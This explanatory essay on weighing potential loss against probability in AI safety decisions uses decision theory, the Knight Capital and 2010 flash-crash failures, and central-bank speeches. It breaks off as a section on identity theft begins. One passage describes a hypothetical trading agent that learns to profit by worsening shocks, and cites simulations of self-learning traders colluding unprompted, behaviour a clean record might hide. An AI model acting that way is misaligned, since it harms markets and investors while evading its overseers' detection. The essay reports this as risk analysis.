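# Potential loss versus probability in safety decisions about powerful AI tools

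## Probability, loss and the break-even point

Decisions about the safety of a technology depend on how likely a bad outcome is and how much damage it would do. The amount of damage, whatever its probability, is the *potential loss* or severity. Engineers and economists usually multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results to get the *expected loss*. People doubt this method for AI tools that will probably do little harm but have a small chance of doing unacceptable or irreversible damage. For such tools, people often advise planning by the size of the loss and not by its probability. That advice can mean at least three things, which lead to different decisions.

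Two imaginary tools are each used for one year. Tool A writes product descriptions for a chain of shops and has a 60% chance of causing a $2 million loss. Tool B routes payments between banks and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Tool B will almost certainly run without incident, but its expected loss is $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion), about 42 times tool A's $1.2 million (0.6 × $2 million).

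Which tool is the greater risk depends on the definition of "risk". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists several current senses, among them the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value. Tool A is riskier in the first sense and tool B in the second. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) reports that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define the word, which gave up after four years and suggested that each author define it in their own way.

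### When a safeguard pays

Expected loss is useful when deciding whether to buy protection. Weather forecasters have a simple model for this decision, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. Someone can pay a cost C for protection, or go without and lose L if the bad event happens. If the protection works fully, there are four cases.

| | Bad outcome happens | Bad outcome does not happen |
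|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bought | C | C |
| No safeguard | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the bad outcome. Buying the safeguard costs C whether or not the bad outcome happens. Going without it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of pL. Buying is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the *break-even probability*.

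Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs $10 million. For tool B, the break-even probability is $10 million divided by $50 billion, which is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Tool B's actual probability is five times that, so the safeguard saves $40 million on average after its cost. For tool A, the same calculation gives 5. Since no probability can exceed 1, the safeguard would be a waste of money even if tool A were certain to fail.

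The case so far for planning by loss depends on tool B's chance of failure. If that chance fell to 1 in 100,000 and nothing else changed, the tool's expected loss would fall to $500,000, less than half of tool A's, and the $10 million safeguard would cost twenty times what it saves. The potential loss would still be $50 billion. Severity determines how low the break-even probability is, but someone still has to estimate whether the tool's chance of failure is above or below it.

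Richardson collects a few cost-loss ratios (C/L) from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel that aircraft load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Tool B's threshold of 0.0002 is one-fiftieth of the lowest of these. This difference matters because the rule "act when p exceeds C/L" gives the best result only when the probabilities are reliable, meaning that they match how often the event occurs. A forecaster can check thousands of rain forecasts against the rain and correct them, but nobody has a comparable record for a new tool and a 1 in 5,000 event.

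The ratio should count only the loss that the safeguard averts, which may be less than the total loss L. In *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a survey of American businesses and farms for NASA, Thompson (1972) put weather losses at about $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warning could have averted only $5.3 billion. If a safeguard stops a fraction e of the loss, the break-even probability rises from C/L to C/(eL). If tool B's safeguard worked half the time, the threshold would be 0.04%. At the original probability of 0.1%, the safeguard is still worth its cost if it averts more than a fifth of the damage.

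Warnings give only partial protection, because people may not heed them. The UK's severe weather service issued early warnings only when the probability reached 60%. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, found this threshold too high by the standard analysis, because severe weather often has a low cost-loss ratio. They suggested that imperfect public compliance might justify it.

### Three meanings of planning by loss

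In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was discussing a set of guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles. One of them calls for efforts against AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact". For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about this principle. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked whether "commensurate" referred to the probabilities, the level of damage, or expected utility. He thought the answers might lead to different conclusions, as they do for the two tools.

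On the mildest reading, planning by loss means remembering that severity multiplies probability, so a severe enough loss can outweigh a low probability. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reasoned this way in the same interviews when he said that even a small probability of an existential risk matters greatly once multiplied by all the people affected. The rule is to compare expected losses, Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the loss in outcome i and pᵢ its probability. A loss that is ten times larger but ten times less likely counts the same. By this rule, tool B is worse than tool A when tool B's chance of loss is 0.1%, but better when that chance is 1 in 100,000. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the reservation that attention should go where it is useful, and sometimes little can be done about the larger risk. In the cost-loss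 table, such a risk has a large L and a small e.

A stronger reading is that large losses deserve more than proportional weight. This is *risk aversion*, which means counting one large loss as worse than many small losses with the same expected total. It is usually expressed through expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. One assigns each outcome a utility, u(xᵢ), and picks the option with the highest Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). If u is a concave function of wealth, each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the one before.

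Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in 1713 in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. If a prize's value to the player grows only with the logarithm of its dollar amount, the game is worth the same as a certain $4.

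The same logarithm can be applied to the two tools. If a fund worth $100 billion bore all the losses, tool B's failure would halve it, lowering the logarithm of its wealth by 0.693. At a 0.1% chance of failure, that risk is as bad as losing $69 million for certain, compared with an expected loss of $50 million. A fund worth $51 billion would have only $1 billion left after the failure, so for it the risk is as bad as a certain loss of $200 million. Tool A's $2 million is so small relative to either fund that the logarithm's curvature makes no visible difference.

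The break-even probability also falls. Richardson points out that a risk-averse user will act at probabilities below C/L, and the logarithm lets us compute how far below. For tool B's $10 million safeguard, the break-even probability drops from 0.02% under the plain ratio to 0.014% for the larger fund and 0.005% for the smaller. These changes are real but not enormous, and at a probability of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%), neither fund should buy the safeguard.

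The strongest reading is that only the worst case matters, whatever its probability. This rule, called *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A planner who follows it prefers tool A to tool B, because its worst possible loss is $2 million rather than $50 billion. She buys the $10 million safeguard for tool B, because its price is then the most she can lose, but declines it for tool A. The table compares the tools under the three rules, with expected utility expressed as the certain loss that the fund would find equally bad.

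| | Expected loss | Equivalent certain loss, $100 billion fund | Equivalent certain loss, $51 billion fund | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, 60% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| Tool B, 0.1% | $50 million | $69 million | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Tool B, 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | $2.0 million | $50 billion |

The rules give different rankings in the bottom row. By expected loss, tool A is now worse than tool B. The larger fund agrees despite its risk aversion, but the smaller fund does not, because tool B could cost it nearly everything it has. The maximin planner's judgment does not change, because tool B is a hundred times safer but its worst case is the same. She would pay $49 billion for the safeguard in either row.

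Maximin also depends heavily on which outcomes the planner lists. If tool A is given an additional one in a trillion chance of a $60 billion loss, its expected loss rises by six cents, but the maximin planner now prefers tool B. This defect is serious if people can invent scenarios freely and much less serious if the list of outcomes is short and credible, which is part of the dispute over maximin in AI policy.

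Risk aversion and maximin are nevertheless related. Rank-dependent expected utility theory allows the weight people give an outcome to differ from its probability, so a cautious person can treat a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome as though it were 1%. Tool B's weighted loss is then $500 million, even without a curved utility function. If the worst outcome gets all the weight, the result is maximin, which Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, calls an extreme form of this decision weighting. He adds that political philosophy has the same division, since John Rawls built a theory of justice based on concern for the worst-off from maximin, while John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from the assumption that rational people maximise expected utility.

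### Kaplan and Garrick's objection to a single number

All three rules reduce a tool to one figure before anyone compares it with another. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), engineers who worked on nuclear safety, thought this reduction came too early. For them, as they wrote in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), and the risk is the whole set of these triplets.

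Kaplan and Garrick called the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "and" to "times", because multiplication equates an improbable disaster with a probable nuisance. If tool B has a 0.0024% chance (about 1 in 42,000) of causing a $50 billion loss, its expected loss is $1.2 million, the same as tool A's, but an insurer, a regulator or a bank would hardly treat the two alike. When there are several scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick draw a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage. Tool A's curve is high but ends at $2 million, while tool B's stays close to zero but extends to $50 billion. Neither curve is above the other at every level of damage, so one cannot simply call either risk the larger.

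This does not refute expected loss as a rule for making decisions. Kaplan and Garrick show how to turn a curve into a single number with a utility function, and they object mainly to how much information is lost in doing so. Anyone who chooses after looking at both curves has also ranked them. The triplets keep the information people need to argue about that ranking, including the kind of damage. Kaplan's later example is a fire with a probability of 0.01% that costs $100,000, injures two people, harms the environment and embarrasses the company. To calculate the expected loss from that fire as a single number, someone must first put a price on the injuries.

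Kaplan and Garrick also included uncertainty about the likelihoods themselves, so they represented a risk as a family of curves. Suppose analysts cannot agree whether tool B's chance of failure is 0.1% or 1 in 100,000, and a manager thinks each figure equally credible. The average is about 0.05%, well above the break-even point, so the safeguard is worthwhile. It is still just worthwhile if she gives the higher figure only one chance in five.

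Critics of a well-known American reactor safety study had complained that its list of accidents must be incomplete, since some scenarios would not have occurred to anyone. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that the same is true of any alternative to reactors. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence that no such event has yet occurred. They could do this because they treated probability as a degree of confidence, which does not require a long run of data.

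For a new AI tool that evidence is thin. Kaplan later illustrated this with laboratory mice. If a hundred of them take a small dose and stay healthy, a high rate of illness is unlikely, but telling apart two very low rates would take thousands of mice. A clean record also doesn't show how large an unimagined loss would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI (the most capable models), raises the deeper doubt that standard probability theory presupposes events one can describe, while people cannot yet conceive of all the relevant events with frontier AI. This is a reason to doubt the precision of any break-even calculation. It does not obviously favour maximin, though, because maximin requires identifying the worst case, and nobody can do that from an incomplete list.

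### What makes a loss unacceptable

Kaplan and Garrick wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because nobody would take one on for nothing. They would have objected to the phrase "simply unacceptable", which people who want to plan by loss often apply to some losses. In their account, a risk is acceptable when it comes with the best available combination of costs, benefits and risks, and even a smaller risk can be unacceptable if cheap precautions would have removed it. Frontier AI has no settled standard for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to tie criteria of acceptable risk to actual harms and how to trade off competing aims when uncertainty is high.

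The most obvious reason to call a loss unacceptable is its size. But if a loss is literally unacceptable at any probability, its severity is infinite, and C/L is zero for every safeguard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a frontier model is safe, faces this problem with existential catastrophe, where even a negligible chance seems to make the severity term infinite. It adopts the principle from British safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This is workable because it takes cost into account again. If the loss really were infinite, every affordable precaution would be worth its cost, and a tiny probability could override any ordinary concern, a problem decision theorists call *fanaticism*.

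Irreversibility is a better reason, because it limits what a person can do after a mistake. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide risk by the "ability to cope", which may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. They say existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once", but they still advise developers to keep reducing the probability of failure by adding "nines" of reliability, each of which cuts it tenfold. Tool B has three nines if its chance of failure is 0.1%, and five if it is 1 in 100,000.

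Simple arithmetic also shows the cost of an irreversible decision. Suppose a perfect test costs $1 million and reveals whether tool B is the one in a thousand that fails. Testing first, and buying the $10 million safeguard only if the test finds the fault, costs $1.01 million on average. Buying the safeguard without testing costs $10 million. The owner can run the test after release if she can withdraw tool B at any time before it does damage, but if release is final, she loses this cheaper option once she releases the tool.

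*Ruin* is a loss after which a person, firm or society cannot continue and recover, so it depends on who bears the loss. Tool A has a 60% chance of causing a $2 million loss, which would ruin a shop with $1 million in capital, so tool A is the one that shopkeeper should worry about. Thompson recognised this for users of weather forecasts. The break-even rule minimises expense over the long run, but several losses in a row could ruin a firm with limited capital before then. For such firms he proposed a minimax strategy, which is maximin applied to losses.

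Finally, the people who suffer the loss may never have agreed to the risk. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, treats when one may expose others to a risk, and whether their consent justifies it, as questions of moral philosophy whose answers tend to be left implicit in risk assessments. William Saunders, in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, proposes that companies building very general AI should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Such a standard also has an economic justification. Suppose tool B belongs to a company worth $1 billion, which is the most it can lose in bankruptcy. The break-even probability for the $10 million safeguard is then 1% for the company, but 0.02% when everyone's losses are counted. If the actual probability is 0.1%, a company that considers only its own losses will leave the safeguard out, and if the loss occurs, the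 other $49 billion will fall on people who had no part in the decision.

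## Automated trading that outperforms people

Trading firms have run automated systems for decades, and regulators have reconstructed a few of the failures almost order by order. Firms use these systems because they trade better than people. On an ordinary day they make a little money, but they can lose a great deal in minutes. The possible loss can grow as a system gets better at trading, so a better system is not necessarily a safer one.

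### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets.

The failure began in an order router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated the old code, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

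In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

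The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information and kept trading.

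Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up, but they could not tell where it came from and had no procedure for disconnecting the router. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the next orders activated it there too. After 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

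A day after the error, Knight first estimated its loss at about $440 million, a figure people still quote. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The trading figures also differ slightly between the SEC's press release, which gives more than 4 million orders, and its order against Knight, which gives millions of orders and 4 million completed trades. The loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

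The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the new code could have averted the loss. Suppose such a check costs $1,000 in staff time. Against a loss of $460 million, its break-even probability is 1 in 460,000, so a manager could have misjudged the chance of a botched installation by a factor of a hundred and still been right to buy the check. The manager did need to ask how much the router, SMARS, could lose, but the SEC found that Knight's compliance reviews never considered what would happen if it malfunctioned. Past losses were also a poor guide. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular fault, but its next loss was about sixty times larger.

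### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router malfunctioned, but most of the programs in the "flash crash" two years earlier seem to have worked as their owners intended. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

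At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers were getting scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold.

Selling more as volume rises makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the early sales, but they did not want to keep the contracts and sold them on. Those sales also counted as volume, so the algorithm's sales target rose as trading became more frantic. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the price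 fell by 5.1%. By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, but many individual securities kept falling for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. Some of the selling came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which limit losses by selling automatically once a price falls to a chosen level.

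Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts at the best price ahead of slower traders and by selling their own holdings as buyers disappeared. Others may share the blame. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against a trader named Navinder Sarao in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash. It accused him of having used "spoofing" algorithms, which place orders that the trader means to cancel, just before the crash. If the causes took that long to sort out, it is hard to believe that anyone could have estimated a useful probability of the crash beforehand.

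### A profitable system that ruins its owner

Knight's disaster and the flash crash each took less than an hour. A trading firm runs a small risk of such an event every day, and the average result of a gamble repeated like this can be very misleading.

A trading system might gain 0.1% on an ordinary day and have a 0.05% chance each day of losing everything. On average it multiplies its owner's money by 0.9995 × 1.001, or 1.0004995, per day. Over 2,500 trading days, roughly ten years, average wealth grows to 1.0004995²⁵⁰⁰, or about 3.5 times the starting amount. But the chance of getting through all 2,500 days is 0.9995²⁵⁰⁰, or 29%, so the chance of losing everything is 71%. That chance passes 50% after about five and a half years. The owners who survive all ten years have 12.2 times what they started with, and the average of 3.5 comes entirely from them.

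Judged by expected value, the system is a good bet every single morning. An owner who follows that rule will put all her money in each time, and if she carries on long enough she is practically certain to lose it. Her mistake is in the size of the stake. The usual remedy is the *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, and which tells a gambler to stake the share of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth. Let f be the share staked, b the gain on a good day and q the chance of losing the stake. The expected daily growth of the logarithm is

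g(f) = (1 − q) ln(1 + fb) + q ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 1 − q − q/b. For this system that is 1 − 0.0005 − 0.5, so the owner should stake just under half of her money and keep the rest where the system cannot touch it.

Bernoulli arrived at the same logarithm in his coin game by considering how people value money, whereas Kelly used it because wealth compounds. Wealth after many days is a product of daily factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose daily average settles near g. A trader with a higher g will therefore almost surely overtake one with a lower g eventually, regardless of how either of them values money.

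The table shows the owner's wealth after 2,500 days as a multiple of the starting amount, if she restores her stake to the same share every day and can start again after a failure. In the remaining 13% of cases, three or more failures occur.

| Share staked | No failure (29%) | One failure (36%) | Two failures (22%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
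| 25% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

As the staked fraction f approaches 1, ln(1 − f) falls without limit, so Kelly's rule forbids staking everything if there is any chance of failure. This follows from the size of the loss alone, which is why similar arithmetic appears in arguments about betting everything on one technology. The probability of failure determines how much to hold back. If the daily chance of failure were one in a million, the right stake would be 99.9%.

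So the trader still needs an estimate of q, and mistakes are expensive. If she thinks the chance of failure is half what it really is, she will stake 75% of her wealth, and the growth implied by g over the 2,500 days drops from 47% to 15%. Experience may not correct her estimate, because the system has a 61% chance of running for 1,000 days, about four years, without a failure. A system with twice the failure rate, which earns nothing on average, would still have a 37% chance of doing the same. Because such estimates can be wrong, many gamblers and investors stake only half of what Kelly's formula recommends, which here would mean a quarter of the trader's wealth and growth of 30%. An investor with small sums in hundreds of unrelated systems has less to fear and can reasonably go by the average return, since some of the systems will survive.

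Banks often summarise trading risk with *value at risk*. The 99% value at risk for one day is the loss that a firm will not exceed with 99% probability. Total failure happens on only 0.05% of days, so this system's one-day value at risk is a gain of 0.1% rather than a loss. It would be the same if total failure were eighteen times as likely. Over 20 days, the chance of total failure is 0.995% and the 99% value at risk is still a gain, of 2%. Over 21 days, the chance is 1.04% and the value at risk is the firm's entire capital, although the system is the same.

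*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. For a single day, that 1% consists of the 0.05% of cases in which the system loses all the capital and 0.95% in which it gains its usual 0.1%. The average is a loss of 4.9% of capital. This is a better measure because it reflects the danger and roughly doubles if failure becomes twice as likely. But the system never loses 4.9% in a day, and a reserve of that size would not cover the loss if it failed. To find out whether the firm would survive, its managers need to know the most the system could lose.

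### How skill can raise the potential loss

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at Exeter, Jonathan Hall (2024) gave an early warning about "deep trading agents", neural networks that would choose trading strategies and carry them out. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called his analysis a thought experiment about the future and said that firms were being rightly cautious at the time.

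One of his imaginary agents, Val, looks for assets whose price differs from their fair value. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to Val, and the human traders will run out of capital and leave. As more money is invested in the same opportunities, each one yields less, so managers borrow more to keep up their returns.

Suppose a fund of $100 million has a 0.05% daily chance of total failure, which gives an expected loss from failure of $50,000 a day. Its engineers reduce the chance to 0.01%, and investors, impressed by the improvement, bring the fund up to $10 billion. The system is now safer in the sense that it fails less often, but the expected loss has risen twentyfold to $1 million a day, and the potential loss is a hundred times larger.

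Hall had seen something similar happen to people. He became a trader in the mid-1990s, when others in the industry envied Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. The fund nearly collapsed in the Russian crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall notes that the data in its value-at-risk calculations didn't go back as far as the turbulence of 1987.

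A fast system can do more damage before anyone intervenes. Knight's staff watched the positions grow, but their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and did not display the limits. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that firms can realistically keep a "human in the loop" for everything an AI agent does. Fewer people may also be able to take over. Hall remembers racing to trade on new economic figures by hand, which he says no sensible person would now try.

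A further danger is that many firms may use much the same system. If twenty firms have unrelated systems, each with a 0.05% daily chance of failure, they will practically never all fail on the same day. If all twenty rely on one model with one flaw, they will all fail together about once in eight years. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second is a *correlated loss*, which hits many parties at once through a shared cause. Hall suspected that once developers agreed on the best design, nobody would have a financial reason to back a different one, though he said this was an intuition. He conceded that agents with different data, settings or time horizons could make a market as varied as today's, and that new AI models might at first make it more varied.

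Hall's second agent, Flo, studies the other traders instead of the assets. Flo could learn that it makes most of its money in unstable markets, in which case it would gain by making any shock worse. Hall cites simulations in which self-learning traders earned profits close to those of a cartel without being told to collude. The danger comes from Flo's skill, so a less skilled version would do less harm. A long clean record would not show that Flo is safe, because the harmful behaviour might not appear until a shock came.

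### The "Ex Machina" simulation

Economists have since tested some of these ideas on simulated investors. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, takes a standard model of a run on a mutual fund and replaces the people with AI agents.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them have to choose between withdrawing and staying. An investor who withdraws receives 1. One who stays receives more if the economy is strong, but less if others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a discount to pay them. If θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of withdrawals, staying pays

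2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W).

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if everybody else stays and 0.79 if the other 29 active investors leave, so the best choice is to do what the others do. Leaving is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when it is above about 0.77, regardless of what the others do.

Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple kind of trial and error. Each kept a score for staying and a score for leaving at every level of θ. It usually took the option with the higher score, then moved that score a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It often picked at random early on, but did so less and less over time. Training ran for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 25 times. The other agents were copies of R1, a language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read a description of the game in a separate session and answered "redeem" or "stay".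 The researchers also analysed the copies' written reasoning to find what each expected the others to do.

In the basic game, both kinds of agent left when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from leaving to staying at the same sharp threshold. Some language models left and others stayed, even though they were identical and had read the same instructions.

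The researchers then added the risk of default. An investor who stayed now got the full return with probability θ, and otherwise nothing. In theory this should not have changed behaviour, because the average payoff was the same, and the language models did behave as before. The Q-learners all withdrew, even when the economy was strong and they would have done better by staying. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

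Suppose θ is 0.9 in the scoring rule and the other 29 have already left. Staying is still worth 1.18 on average, compared with 1 for leaving. But a default pays nothing and cuts the score for staying by a tenth, so two defaults in a row lower it from 1.18 to 0.95, and the agent then prefers to leave. After that, the score can recover only if the agent happens to choose staying at random, which becomes very rare.

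This result suggests that giving extra weight to large losses is not always cautious. The Q-learners in effect gave a rare loss more weight than its probability justified, and together they caused a run on a healthy fund.

The evidence for Hall's worry about similar systems is mixed. Thirty copies of one language model did not herd in the middle range, where herding would have been easiest. They did act alike once each had a slightly inaccurate private reading of the economy, because this gave them a common basis for predicting one another. The game also differs greatly from a real market, since its thirty agents each make a single yes-or-no choice and no authority can call a halt. It shows that the way an agent learns can determine whether a sound fund survives, but not how likely a real run is.

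### Capping the loss without a probability

Breeden told a central banking conference in June 2026 that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly. The Bank of England was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden suggested the simulations could also explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals, and whether markets needed something like a kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. British lawmakers had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it denied, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

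Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said traders' reliance on AI models could lead to herding and self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. TNOnline's Brazilian report *Fed* says he also feared that heavily indebted hedge funds could set off cascades of forced sales.

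Barr also worried about bank deposits. Customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, but an AI agent could move their money at the first sign of trouble. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run might happen in minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) lists the controls he asked for, including explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do.

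Breeden gave no probability for a market meltdown, and a kill switch or a technical limit can work without one. The plainest example is a position limit. If a program may hold at most K dollars of shares and their price falls by a fraction d, the loss is Kd, which can never be more than K. No probability appears in the formula. (The ceiling is less firm for shares sold short, because a price can more than double.)

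Knight had such a limit, set at $2 million, on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit, and Knight lost about 7% of their value. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

A limit is useful only if it acts before the trade. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades were made, and it relied on someone noticing them. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders in advance and block those that would exceed a preset amount of capital or that look like duplicates. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule.

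Circuit breakers, such as the five-second pause in 2010, halt trading in a whole market or a single stock after a large price move. The SEC reported that within weeks of the crash, American exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock that moved more than 10% in five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction, because traders then have to submit their prices together instead of competing on speed.

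Someone must still choose the limit. A low limit makes the firm miss profitable trades every day, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails, so the firm still needs the break-even calculation. But the firm can set an upper bound without a forecast. If it can survive losing at most $300 million, it should not let a program lose more than that. This bound follows from the firm's capital, and Kelly's rule against staking everything has the same basis. To choose a limit below the bound, the firm needs to estimate probabilities.

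Controls can also shift a loss to someone else. A limit that blocks new orders does little harm to other traders, but a stop-loss order forces a sale, which pushes the price down for everyone. Hall names similar stop-loss practices as a possible cause of herding. In 2010 many small investors' stop-loss orders went through at absurd prices. A pause in one market may leave others exposed, as it did when individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The rules that followed did not prevent another flash crash on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

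### How much harm the failures did

Sceptics are right that the market recovered in 2010. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Kirilenko and colleagues think that such crashes shake some people's confidence for a while but probably do little to the market's ability to allocate money and risk. The flash crash came nowhere near ruining the market as a whole, but it could have ruined a fund that had borrowed heavily and had to sell at 2:45, before prices recovered. The rebound also doesn't show that controls are unnecessary, because it began just after one of them had halted trading on the market.

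Knight's shareholders bore most of its loss, and the company survived for almost a year before it merged with a rival. Its orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks they made up more than half of the trading while prices moved by over 10%, though the SEC notes that some investors got better prices as a result and others worse. Much of the $460 million was a transfer from Knight to the people it traded with. Knight itself therefore had the strongest reason to want a cap. The public's interest in a cap lies mainly in preventing a larger loss. If the router had run until Knight could no longer pay, the other parties to its trades would have borne the remaining losses, and in 1998 the prospect of a failure on that scale led the Federal Reserve to intervene.

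The hope that varied agents will steady the markets is harder to judge. *Ex Machina* offers it some support, since the language models did not abandon a sound fund, while the Q-learners did. Hall counters that investors will keep moving their money to whichever design performs best. The simulation does not test this, because its agents do not compete for capital. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. An institution can find that out by asking them, but it cannot find out the probability of a run that way.

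## Automated identity theft

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning, and one company bore most of it. Losses from identity theft are usually spread across a great many victims. Thieves use other people's personal details to borrow money, open accounts or claim benefits, and they usually take a modest sum from each person. A large bank can be sure that some of its customers will be victims this month. For most of today's fraud, probability therefore matters more than potential loss in decisions about AI tools that automate this crime. But if many accounts rely on the same identity check, the potential loss can become the main concern even though the expected loss has not changed.

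### Which stages AI automates

Jennah Haque, a reporter at Bloomberg, received a welcome package from a Florida college she had never applied to. Someone had submitted 13 college applications in her name, along with several requests for financial aid that could have brought in more than $50,000 in student loans. The thief had her correct name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and got only her high school wrong.

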